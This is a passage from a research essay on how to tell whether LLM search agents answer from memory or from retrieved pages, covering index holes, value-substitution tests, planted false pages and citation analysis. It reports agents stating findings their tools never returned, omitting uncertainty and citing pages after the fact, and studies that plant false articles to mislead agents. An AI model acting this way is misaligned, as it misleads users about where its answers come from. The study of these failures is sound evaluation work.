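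The researchers used 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent answered every question twice, once with the full index and once with an "index hole", made by deleting the articles that supported the answer and any other passage that contained it. The researchers then checked all 266,969 passages that agents had seen in the runs with holes, and none contained the answer. A correct answer in those runs could only have come from memory, a stronger guarantee than BrowseComp-Plus offers.

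The tool returned five irrelevant passages in the ordinary condition, while in the main refusal condition it returned only a short message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. Across both question sets, two Qwen3 models declined 97% of unanswerable questions in the refusal condition, up from 23%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 57%, up from 28%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only about two percentage points more often and kept answering from memory.

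A third condition used the ordinary tool but added an instruction for the agent to answer "unknown" rather than guess when the results held no evidence. The table gives the results on Natural Questions with the answer deleted. Each cell gives the share of questions the agent declined, followed by the share it answered correctly from memory.

| Agent | Irrelevant passages | Message reporting a miss | Irrelevant passages, told not to guess |
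|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% / 4.3% | 90.7% / 1.9% | 19.5% / 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% / 5.8% | 99.6% / 0.0% | 33.5% / 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% / 14.8% | 34.2% / 17.1% | 24.9% / 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% / 35.0% | 1.6% / 36.6% | 11.3% / 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% / 41.6% | 2.7% / 46.3% | 21.4% / 22.2% |

How much a model seems to remember depends on how the tool reports a miss. Qwen3-32B answered 5.8% of the questions correctly from memory when it got irrelevant passages and none when it got the message, although its weights were the same both times. Someone who ran only the test with the message might conclude that the model remembered none of the answers.

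Small changes in wording also affected how often Haiku declined to answer. It declined 17.5% of the Natural Questions items when the tool put a low-confidence warning above the usual passages, and 34.2% when the warning replaced them. When the warning also included a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown", Haiku declined 69.6%, and its correct answers from memory fell from 17.1% to 9.3%.

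Telling Opus 5.5 not to guess cut its correct answers from memory from 41.6% to 22.2%, but its wrong answers only from 52.9% to 50.6%. This makes it plausible that the prompts in *LiveBrowseComp* account for much of the drop there. However, Sonnet 5.5 lost only about four points, and *LiveBrowseComp* did not run its blocking experiment on either model.

Misleading passages had a smaller effect on the strongest models' memory. When the message replaced the passages, Opus 5.5 gained 4.7 points in correct answers and Sonnet 5.5 gained 1.6. With the ordinary tool, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied text from an irrelevant passage, but most of those agents probably didn't know the correct answer to begin with. These questions are also much easier than BrowseComp's, where a model may have only a tentative guess that a few irrelevant pages could lead it to abandon.

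Search-R1, a smaller model trained to use search, almost never declined to answer. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal from the search tool, its reasoning described a finding the tool had not returned. After four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had found out that Polonius was Laertes's father. That is true in *Hamlet*, but the model could only have got it from its weights.

### Relying on memory and failing to use it

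The blocked scores show that agents rarely answer correctly unless the index contains supporting pages. Liu and colleagues used the full corpus and the same retrieval model as *LiveBrowseComp*, and measured accuracies of 74.1% for GLM 5.1, 69.2% for Kimi K2.6 and 68.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the evidence blocked, those models solved 9.4%, 2.3% and 7.0%, even with four attempts. The two studies set up their agents differently, but deleting about a twentieth of the documents seems to lower the scores by around nine-tenths.

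*LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a sign that agents depend on memory, but it seems to show strong dependence on the web. If agents took their answers straight from memory, they should have kept most of them when the pages disappeared, as Opus 5.5 did on the easier questions. Liu and colleagues found a similar figure, 2.2%, for agents that had not retrieved a gold document, and took it as a sign that memory alone supplies few answers.

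Both readings can be right if agents use memory to decide what to look for but want a page before they commit to an answer. Let *m* be the share of questions whose answers a model can recall, and *r* the share of those answers that it still gives when no page supports them. If the remaining pages don't help it find any answers, its blocked score is

$$m \times r$$

Using the mean closed-book score of 26.1% for *m*, a blocked score of 6.2% gives an *r* of about 0.24. With the full index, the agent can find support for an answer it recalls, so *r* could be close to 1, and memory might account for as many as 26 points of its normal score. A low *r* in the blocked test shows that the agent seldom gives an unsupported answer from memory, but not how many of its supported answers started from memory.

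Suppose two agents both solve 60% of questions with the full index, 26% closed-book and 6% with the evidence blocked. With the full index, the first agent recalls 26 answers out of every 100 questions, confirms them by searching, and finds the other 34 on the web. The second finds all 60 by following clues from page to page, and recalls those 26 only when a closed-book prompt tells it to guess. When the evidence is blocked, both give up on most of the questions they could have answered from memory. Their scores are the same even though, with the full index, memory supplied nearly half of the first agent's answers and none of the second's. To tell the agents apart, researchers would need to know whether each answer appeared in the agent's reasoning before or after it appeared on a page.

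## Changing the fact on the page and watching the answer

Evidence blocking changes what an agent can find, and the agent may react by searching longer or giving up. Value substitution leaves the page in place and changes one fact on it. In the television example, researchers would replace the title on the cast list with that of a different series. If the agent then names the different series, its answer came from the page. If it still names the original, its answer came from memory or from an unaltered page.

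### Origins in question answering

The method comes from research on systems that read a passage and then answer a question about it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany, changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and asked a model whom the US fought in World War I. The model still answered Germany. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between a text and what a model learned in training a knowledge conflict. If $p_o$ is the number of questions on which a model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the number on which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

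$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A model that Longpre and colleagues trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It kept the original answer on up to 20% of questions and often gave a third answer, which the ratio doesn't count. Newer models follow the text more often. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of the test on four models with seven or eight billion weights, and the models gave the substitute answer in 67 to 75% of cases.

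### The three conditions of AcquaBench

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) adapts value substitution to agents that search in several steps. Its test, AcquaBench, uses questions from HotpotQA, each of which comes with a small set of Wikipedia passages. The agent searches those passages instead of the web, and it answers every question under three conditions. In CLEAN, it has only the original passages. In GOLD, one passage also contains an added sentence that states the correct answer. In SHAM, the same sentence is added to the same passage, but with a wrong answer in place of the correct one. The wrong answer is another question's correct answer, chosen for its similar type and length.

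CLEAN provides the original passages, which include the facts needed to work out the answer, so a correct answer may come from memory, reading, or both.

Let $Y^C$, $Y^G$ and $Y^S$ be 1 if the agent answers correctly under CLEAN, GOLD and SHAM, and 0 if it does not. Luo and Peng compare averages over all runs:

$$\Delta_{GC} = \mathrm{E}[Y^G - Y^C], \qquad \Delta_{GS} = \mathrm{E}[Y^G - Y^S]$$

The first contrast, GOLD minus CLEAN, isn't enough to show that the agent used the added answer. The added sentence shares words with the question, so it may change which passages the search engine returns and what the agent does next. These changes could raise the score even if the sentence gave the wrong answer. A follow-up check used 80 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had failed under CLEAN. The model got 43.8% of them right when the added sentence was correct and 13.8% right when it was wrong. Some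 of the improvement under GOLD therefore didn't come from the answer in the sentence.

GOLD minus SHAM removes that part, because the passages differ only in the value. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that some earlier tests instead rewrote whole passages, which can change the sentence structure and the position of the evidence along with the fact.

The second contrast has a complication of its own, because it adds the benefit of a correct sentence to the harm of a wrong one:

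$$\Delta_{GS} = (\text{GOLD} - \text{CLEAN}) + (\text{CLEAN} - \text{SHAM})$$

A model could get a large result mostly because false sentences mislead it.

### Results on 135 questions

Luo and Peng drew 150 questions and kept the 135 for which they could write a suitable sentence. Each model answered every question through four channels: a document search, a lookup tool, a memory store and a subagent that reports back. All four return the same five passages for the same query and differ only in name and format, so they are more like four layouts of one experiment than four separate experiments. This gave 540 runs per model in each condition.

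| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus CLEAN | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

All three models scored much higher when the added sentence was correct than when it was wrong. For Llama, the difference was 25.9 points. The correct sentence raised its score by about 18 points, and the wrong one lowered it by about 8.

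One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. Under CLEAN, Llama named Resnais and two other people, which was wrong. Under GOLD, its first search returned a passage with an added sentence naming Alain Robbe-Grillet, and Llama gave that answer. Under SHAM, the added sentence read "The screenplay for Alain Resnais' second film is Oldham County", and Llama answered "Oldham County". The GOLD and SHAM answers clearly came from the page. Since Oldham County is a place and not a person, Llama doesn't seem to have checked the sentence against anything in its memory.

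Many other answers did not follow the altered sentence. Llama was right in 243 runs under SHAM, and in 234 of them it had retrieved the passage with the false sentence before answering. Those answers did not necessarily come from memory, because the original evidence was still available in other passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that question-answering models tended to give the original answer when researchers altered only some of the passages. When the researchers altered all of them, the models still gave the original answer in 2 to 15% of cases. Researchers can attribute an unchanged answer to memory only if they change the fact everywhere the agent might find it, which AcquaBench does not do.

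The added answers also hid a difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points above Qwen2.5-14B under CLEAN and 0.6 points below it under GOLD. The 0.6-point gap is too small to show that the smaller model was better, so anyone who saw only the GOLD scores would have concluded that the two were about equal.

### Splitting the answer between two pages

In a harder version with 36 questions, no single page gives the answer. One question asks who a film is dedicated to. One page states that the film is dedicated to "Key-fbbab9ed", and another states that this code stands for Sam Phillips. In SHAM, the code stands for St. Vincent instead.

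GOLD still beat SHAM, by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for Qwen2.5-32B. Most of Qwen's gap came from the wrong code, which lowered its score by 10.4 points relative to CLEAN. The correct code raised it by only 4.2, a difference that could be chance. Qwen did not always fail by copying the wrong value. On the film question under SHAM, it answered that the evidence did not specify the person.

Luo and Peng also tested a detector that looks for copied answers in the record of a run. For each page $s$ that the agent saw, the detector calculates $r_q(s)$, the share of the question's words that appear on the page, and $r_a(s)$, the share of the words in the agent's answer that appear there. It multiplies the two and keeps the highest result:

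$$\text{coloc} = \max_s \; r_q(s)\, r_a(s)$$

A high score means one page contained both the question and the answer. The researchers compared runs that succeeded only because an answer had been added with ordinary successes under CLEAN. They measured how often the detector scored the first kind higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

It did so 93 to 97% of the time with a single added sentence, but only 38% of the time for Llama and 14% for Qwen when the answer was split over two pages. The successful run on the film question scored 0.118 because the page with Sam Phillips's name shared few words with the question. The agents were still using the added information, but someone searching the records for a single page that gave away the whole answer would have missed these runs and flagged honest ones.

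### Limits of planted sentences

AcquaBench used models with 8 to 32 billion weights from two families released in 2024. Current search agents may check a suspicious sentence against other pages more carefully. The questions also favour short answers. Answers averaged about 2.5 words for the 135 questions that remained and about 8 words for the 15 that were removed. A sentence that answers the question outright is also easier to use than the scattered clues on most web pages.

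Stronger agents do follow false pages, though. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results in an artificial web. The accuracy of six frontier models collapsed. Although true sources were available, the models barely searched more than before. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) planted misleading documents for agents that write long reports, and the agents sometimes adopted the false conclusions. How often they did so depended on the model and on the source's style and apparent authority, but little on the source's rank in the search results.

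Researchers also need to know how often an agent's answer changes when the facts on the page stay the same. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tested an agent with paraphrases and with edits that changed the meaning, such as deleting a birthplace or altering a value. The agent kept its answer after 92.21% of paraphrases, so rewording alone can change an answer, though not often. When the meaning changed, the agent correctly changed its answer or declined to give one in 69.36% of cases.

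Scoring can distort the result too. In a third version of AcquaBench, the added sentence used a short form of the answer, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street", but the scorer expected the full form. Qwen2.5-32B's score fell from 73.0% under CLEAN to 62.5% under GOLD. The model probably copied the short form and was marked wrong, so the page's influence would have shown up as a lower score.

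Pagadala and colleagues found a more extreme case in a small trial. A model gave 400 answers without a misleading hint and 400 with one, and all 800 were right. But the scorer marked only 154 correct without the hint and none with it, because it rejected every answer that ended with a source marker, and the hint made the model add the marker more often.

### Putting the wrong answer in the conversation

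Pagadala and colleagues also reversed value substitution, so that the pages were correct and the model's earlier answer was wrong. They reused the wrong closed-book answers from their test with unhelpful pages, which covered 709 different BrowseComp-Plus questions. This time they gave each model up to 3,000 words from the supporting pages, including a passage with the correct answer.

In some runs, the conversation also contained the model's wrong answer. One version presented it as the model's own confident reply. In another, the user said they were certain of it and asked the model to confirm it.

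| Model | Accuracy with no earlier answer shown | Change after its own confident answer | Change when the user insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Gemma 4 | 96.5% | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |

The first column already tests whether models follow the page or their memory, because every model had got every one of its questions wrong without the pages. With the pages, three of the four answered nearly all of them correctly. This suggests that models usually follow a clear passage over a wrong recollection, at least on obscure questions, where the recollection may be little more than a guess.

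Nemotron did much worse once the wrong answer appeared in the conversation. It repeated that answer in 27.5% of its responses after its own confident reply and in 49.1% when the user insisted. When gpt-oss stopped giving a correct answer under pressure from the user, it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. The two versions differ in speaker, wording and the request to confirm, so we can't attribute the larger losses in the last column to the user's insistence alone.

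These losses measure the effect of a sentence in the conversation, and the weights were the same in every column. A search agent also writes down guesses as it works and rereads them at each step, so an agent built on a model like Nemotron might stick with an early guess because it had written it down, even after finding a page that contradicts it.

When Pagadala and colleagues gave two of the models search tools, adding a tentative wrong guess to the conversation raised the share of runs that ended with that guess from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that ended this way had retrieved the gold document, which could have corrected the guess. Eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs had retrieved it, but only three had opened it. Most of these agents therefore never read the full page.

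This also matters for value substitution, since an altered page is unlikely to change an agent's answer if the agent doesn't open it. In a separate set of runs, the researchers put the gold document at the top of the first search results. The agents still opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36 to 46% of runs. Putting the passage directly into the conversation worked better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage.

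### Conflicts that arise during a search

An experiment doesn't need to plant a false fact if the model already holds a false belief. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that a model got wrong with confidence, then observed what happened when it searched. They asked each model a question closed-book, then asked whether it stood by its answer. If it stood by a wrong answer, the question went into the conflict set. The comparison set contained questions on which the model was confidently right or had no firm belief.

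This left few conflicts on BrowseComp for most models. GPT-5 answered 1,223 of the 1,266 questions but stood by only 58 of its answers, of which 51 were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood by 124, of which 116 were wrong. So these two models were hardly ever confident in a correct answer. If the models in the evidence-blocking experiment were similar, that would help explain why they so rarely gave a remembered answer without a page to support it.

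Sun and colleagues then ran five agents on both sets, with up to 50 steps per question. The table shows how often each agent's final answer was correct.

| Agent | BrowseComp, conflict | BrowseComp, comparison | GAIA, conflict | GAIA, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra with Nemotron 8B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 55.2% | 44.0% | 81.8% | 56.0% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 29.4% | 28.3% | 51.0% | 65.4% |
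| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B | 14.0% | 3.0% | 63.6% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 6.7% | 1.1% | 53.8% | 46.5% |

On BrowseComp, none of the agents was less accurate when it held a confident wrong belief. But the two sets contain different questions, so the table doesn't show that false beliefs help. A model may commit to an answer more readily when it knows something about the subject, and that knowledge may also help it search. The GAIA figures are even less reliable, because the conflict sets for Sonnet and the two Qwen models had only 11 to 13 questions.

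In the conflict column for BrowseComp, Claude Code correctly answered about 64 of the 116 questions after Sonnet had stood by a different answer. Memory alone probably doesn't explain these correct answers. The agent most likely found them on the web, though some may have come from leaked copies of the benchmark.

A GPT-5 judge also assessed whether the agent in each run had recognised a conflict or a missing fact. On BrowseComp, Claude Code scored 90 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Yet according to the judge, Claude Code did not tell the user about a specific uncertainty in any of its wrong final answers. It is difficult to judge whether an agent has recognised a conflict, and on a sample of 50 cases, the GPT-5 judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 70% of the time.

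The researchers then added an instruction to name conflicts and report any remaining uncertainty. On BrowseComp, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that did so rose by 28 points, but its accuracy fell by about six points. Claude Code reported uncertainty in only 3.9% of its wrong answers even with the instruction. Someone reading only the final answers would therefore have seen few of the conflicts in the searches.

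### When the page and memory agree

The main objection to value substitution is that it makes the page disagree with the model's memory. The result shows which source the model uses when the two differ, but on an ordinary page they usually agree, and either one could supply the answer.

Suppose an agent recalls the correct title of the television series and then opens a cast list that researchers have altered. It might trust the page over its memory and give the false title. With the real cast list, it would only have confirmed the title it remembered. Researchers would conclude from the substitution test that the agent got its answer from the page, even though it knew the correct title before it searched.

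How much a model defers to what it reads also depends on factors unrelated to its memory, such as wording. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts with false claims about the colors of familiar things. The model followed the claims 90% of the time when they were worded like "The grass is definitely purple", but 14% of the time when the prompt called them unverified rumors. A substitution test could therefore make the same model appear to rely on the page or on memory, depending on how confidently the altered page was written.

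A model's instructions also affect whether it follows an altered page. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash altered passages and measured how often it still answered correctly. Telling it to override passages that conflicted with established facts raised its accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that models are less likely to follow a page that contradicts a fact they learned when that fact is popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Results from famous facts may therefore be a poor guide to how models handle the obscure ones in BrowseComp.

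Some researchers have tried to study agreement between the page and the model's memory directly by looking inside the model. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) measured how much the internal processing of a question's subject contributed to the answer. In Llama-2, with 50 factual prompts, the contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0375 when the prompt included a relevant passage. This suggests that the model relied much less on memory when it was given the passage. But the experiment used small models that received the passage at the start, whereas a search agent may have recalled an answer long before it opens a page.

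Asking a model where its answer came from is less informative than it seems. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a document and asked questions such as what the capital of France is. The models answered "Paris" whether or not the document was relevant, but they named the document as their source when it contained the answer and their own knowledge when it was irrelevant. The researchers then copied the stored internal state for the question and answer from one run into the other. The stated source changed every time, although the document and the answer stayed the same, so the stated source depends on something the model stored while answering. Afendulev and colleagues caution that this stored information could record that the model used the document, or only that the document was there.

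The objection is much weaker when the model can't recall the answer. If an agent fails a question closed-book several times and then gives whatever value researchers put on the page, the page probably didn't override a correct memory. AcquaBench comes closest to this in the runs that failed under CLEAN, where the models succeeded 32 to 39 points more often with the correct sentence than with the wrong one.

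Separating the questions this way would also make the memorization ratio easier to interpret. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that a low ratio may mean only that the model never knew the original answer. Calculating the ratio only on questions the model can answer closed-book would measure how often the agent defers to the page over its memory. The remaining questions would show whether it can read an answer off a page.

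Even then, value substitution tests only the last step of a search. Changing the title on a cast list can't show whether a partial memory led the agent to that page.

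## Reading the agent's queries, pages and citations

Researchers can also read the record of a run without removing tools, deleting pages or altering facts. The record contains the model's written reasoning, its queries, the text it retrieved and the citations in its final answer. It shows how the agent got to a page, which those interventions don't.

### Where a query comes from

*LiveBrowseComp* examined the records of agents searching BrowseComp-Plus. It called a query model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if that information first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. According to The Decoder's news article on the study, *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, the chart rises to between 70 and 80%.

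*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents search mainly from their own hypotheses and use the web to support them. The category of model-originated queries is too broad to support this conclusion, because it includes queries that contain no guess at the answer. An agent looking for the television series might reason that a man with thirty years in law enforcement could have been a sheriff, and search for actors who were sheriffs' sons. This query counts as model-originated because the word "sheriff" first appears in the model's reasoning, but the model inferred it from the question and recalled nothing about the series. A query that repeats a clue word for word is even harder to classify, because its information came from the question. The paper doesn't explain how it labelled such queries, or whether people or a language model did the labelling.

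A query may draw on memory without containing a guess worth confirming. Liu and colleagues describe a question whose clues concern a US state, including its population growth and the year its governor married. The answer is the mountain bluebird, Idaho's state bird. Kimi K2.6 tested candidate states and capitals, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, against the clues until Idaho fit. The capitals' names came from training, but the model needed the pages to choose among them. This falls somewhere between confirmation and discovery, since Idaho was on the model's list before any page supported it, but so were many wrong answers.

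GLM 5.1 handled the same question in the way *LiveBrowseComp* warns about. It misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Counting model-originated queries would not distinguish this run from Kimi's.

Failing searches may explain the rise in later rounds. Agents usually stop soon after they find an answer, so incorrect runs tend to be longer. If rounds are numbered from the start of each run, the later ones come mostly from failing searches, where an agent that has found no leads on the pages has to think of new ones itself.

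*LiveBrowseComp* also reports that agents often just rephrase a query after it fails. Liu and colleagues compared the words in consecutive queries and found near-identical repeats in at most 1.5% of cases for five of their six agents, and in 5.0% for gpt-oss-120b. In 44 to 70% of cases, the two queries had less than a quarter of their words in common. The two findings may be compatible, because comparing words alone can't distinguish a paraphrase in different words from a query that tries a new direction.

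The measure can also miss a model's use of memory. A model might recall the title of the series without writing it down, see it in a search result, and then search for it by name. The measure would count that query as retrieval-originated.

### Whether the agent uses what it retrieves

*LiveBrowseComp* also measures how often agents use evidence for the correct answer after retrieving it. It counts the evidence as used if it appears in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1.

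These figures suggest that agents ignore most of the evidence they find, but some of that evidence may be repeats. In Liu and colleagues' runs, 20 to 29% of searches returned supporting documents, but the agent had already seen all of them. If an agent retrieves the same cast list four times and mentions it only after the first, its rate is 25%, even though it missed nothing. *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't state whether it counted repeats. An agent may also return to a page after more than three rounds, or use it in ways that are hard to spot. Luo and Peng's detector, for example, missed answers put together from two pages.

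A higher rate would not show that agents were discovering answers either, because an agent would mention the cast list whether it first learned the title there or already had the title in mind and used the list to confirm it.

### Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps

Liu and colleagues used the documents that agents retrieved, which are easy to identify with BrowseComp-Plus labels. They ran six agents once on each of the 830 questions, with the same search engine, and sorted the failures into retrieval gaps, where the agent never retrieved a gold document, and utilization gaps, where it retrieved at least one but still didn't give the correct answer.

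Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of failures for five of the agents and 48.0% for Kimi K2.6, counting runs that ended without an answer. When Liu and colleagues excluded those runs, retrieval gaps fell to 24.4% of Kimi's failures, so most of its wrong answers came after it had retrieved a gold document.

An agent that counts as having retrieved the evidence may not have seen everything it needed to answer. The search tool returned only a snippet of up to 512 tokens from each document, and the decisive sentence may have been elsewhere on the page. Retrieving one gold document was also enough to count, although some questions need several. In 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, the agent had retrieved only some of the gold documents.

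The two gaps classify only failures, so they don't show where correct answers came from. An agent that recalled the television series and one that found it by searching both count as correct. Liu and colleagues' evidence on correct answers is the comparison on 366 questions mentioned earlier, in which agents that had retrieved a gold document were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. It compares agents answering the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the result.

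### How memory can lead to the page

The 2.2% seems low at first next to the closed-book scores. Three of Liu and colleagues' agents used models that had solved between 22.5% and 25.5% of questions without tools in *LiveBrowseComp*, so these agents might be expected to get more than 2.2% right when they miss the gold documents.

One explanation is that memory can affect the answer through the query:

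$$\text{memory} \rightarrow \text{query} \rightarrow \text{page} \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

An agent that finds the gold document by searching for a title it remembers counts toward the 73.8%, not the 2.2%. Most agents that miss the gold documents didn't know what to search for, so they would rarely be right even if many of the successful searches had started from memory.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an agent can recall the answers to 20% of questions. When it recalls the answer, it retrieves a gold document 95% of the time, and when it doesn't, 60% of the time. Among the runs that miss the gold documents, the share in which it recalls the answer is

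$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.05}{0.20 \times 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.01}{0.33} \approx 3\%$$

If the agent gives its remembered answer in two thirds of those runs, it will be right about 2% of the time without a gold document, close to the 2.2% Liu and colleagues found. But among the runs that retrieve a gold document, it recalled the answer in 28% (0.19 out of 0.67), so retrieving the gold page doesn't prove that the agent discovered the answer by searching. Agents that recall nothing could also produce the 2.2% by occasionally guessing correctly from pages that support only some of the clues.

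The choice of questions probably lowers the figure further. The 366 questions leave out those for which all six agents retrieved a gold document, many of which are probably about better-known subjects that models are more likely to remember. They also leave out questions for which no agent retrieved a gold document, and memory is unlikely to have helped much with those.

The 2.2% is also pooled across the six agents, and weaker agents contribute more of the runs behind it. Gpt-oss-120b retrieved no gold document on about 40% of all the questions, while the agent that did best on this measure retrieved none on only 14%. Weaker agents may also remember less, so the figure could be noticeably higher for GLM 5.1 or Kimi K2.6 alone.

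The closed-book scores also count the best of four guesses, whereas Liu and colleagues gave each agent one attempt and counted unfinished runs as failures. The evidence-blocking experiment suggested, too, that search agents seldom give an answer they can't support.

The same difficulty affects Liu and colleagues' explanation of why some agents do better than others. They found that adjusting for how much evidence each agent retrieved removed 56 to 60% of each stronger agent's lead over gpt-oss-120b on the same questions. They take this as a sign that strong agents do better because they write queries that find evidence. But a model that knows more can also write better queries. If GLM 5.1 finds a page because it remembers an actor's name, adjusting for retrieval removes the advantage it got from memory as well as any it got from searching skill.

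Researchers could learn more from the same records by combining them with closed-book runs. They could take the questions that GLM 5.1 repeatedly fails without tools and count how many it answers correctly after retrieving a gold document. The model would be much less likely to have known those answers before searching, though memory of a related fact might still have shaped its queries.

Researchers could also check whether each answer appeared first in the agent's reasoning or on a page, although a model may recall an answer without writing it down. Neither *LiveBrowseComp* nor Liu and colleagues report this comparison for final answers.

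### Pages that open one at a time

Another approach is to stop the agent from using a remembered answer to find the page. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with WebDetective, 200 questions that agents answer using a masked copy of Wikipedia. One question is who Kane Cornes's father is. The reference route goes from Kane's page to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, then to her husband Graham. Each name stays hidden until the agent has visited the page before it, so an agent that remembers Graham Cornes can't jump to the evidence by searching for his name.

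WebDetective's questions also leave out the hints that other benchmarks provide. A HotpotQA-style question would list each link, as in "the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes". A BrowseComp-style question would describe Graham as a former footballer and radio presenter whose much younger wife ran for office. A WebDetective question includes only what a person would want to know, so the agent has to work out which connections matter.

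To build the questions, Song and colleagues started with pairs of linked Wikipedia pages, blocked the direct link and found the shortest other route between the pages. They kept a question only if Qwen3-235B failed it without the evidence, answered it with all the evidence, and failed it when any one piece was missing. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 of these questions and kept 200. This screening makes it unlikely that Qwen3-235B could recall the answers from memory, but other models might be able to.

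The masking doesn't prevent an agent from giving an answer it remembers, and Song and colleagues chose to give credit for valid recall. When an agent skips a page on the reference route, they test whether the model knows the missing fact by asking it to complete a sentence such as "Kane Cornes has brother". Let $k_i$ be 1 if the agent either visited the page for link $i$ or passed this test, and 0 otherwise. The agent has sufficient knowledge for a question with $n$ links if

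$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} k_i = 1$$

An agent can also qualify by another route if a language model can answer the question from the pages it visited. The Search Score then adds correct answers that fall short of this standard, provided the agent searched and took no more steps than the reference route. If $S$ is the set of questions with sufficient knowledge, $C$ the set of these additional correct answers, and $N$ the number of questions, then

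$$\text{Search Score} = \frac{|S| + |C|}{N}$$

The table gives results for five of the 25 models, all released in 2025. The last column is the size of $C$, worked out from the difference between the two scores.

| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Search Score | Correct answers | Additional answers credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 101 of 200 | 2 |
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 78.0% | 112 of 200 | 14 |
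| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 77.5% | 101 of 200 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 76.5% | 89 of 200 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.0% | 23.5% | 48 of 200 | 15 |

Nearly a third of gpt-oss-120b's correct answers are in the last column. Song and colleagues describe these as efficient combinations of search and memory, but some may be plain recall. A model could know who Kane's father is without knowing anything about his brother's stepmother. If it ran a single search before answering, it would meet the rule, and the answer would count as good searching in its Search Score.

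The sufficient-knowledge figures also mix the two sources. GPT-5's 79.0% could come mostly from pages it visited or include many facts it recalled when tested. Song and colleagues recorded both, so publishing them separately would show how many links each agent had found on a page and could not recall. Small differences between the scores may be unreliable, because two rows of the published results don't fit the formula. The Search Score can't be lower than sufficient knowledge, but DeepSeek-V3.1 has a Search Score of 56.5% and sufficient knowledge of 61.5%. Qwen3-235B's Search Score is also lower than its sufficient knowledge, by half a point.

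A model that can produce a fact when asked directly may still not use it when answering after a search. Song and colleagues took wrong answers from agents with sufficient knowledge and gave each model the question again with only the reference pages it had visited. If the model still failed, they classed the error as forgetting. If it succeeded, they concluded that irrelevant material in the original search had misled it. Forgetting was about ten percentage points more common on average, though GPT-5 was misled more often than it forgot.

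### Citations added after the answer

Most users never see an agent's queries, so they can judge only by its citations. But the model may cite a page that supports an answer it already had, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalization.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether models cite pages for superficial reasons. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Each model answered questions from five supplied passages and cited one passage per sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from the model's sentence into a passage it hadn't cited, left the other passages unchanged, and asked the same question again.

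In one case, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there. The table shows how often citations changed this way.

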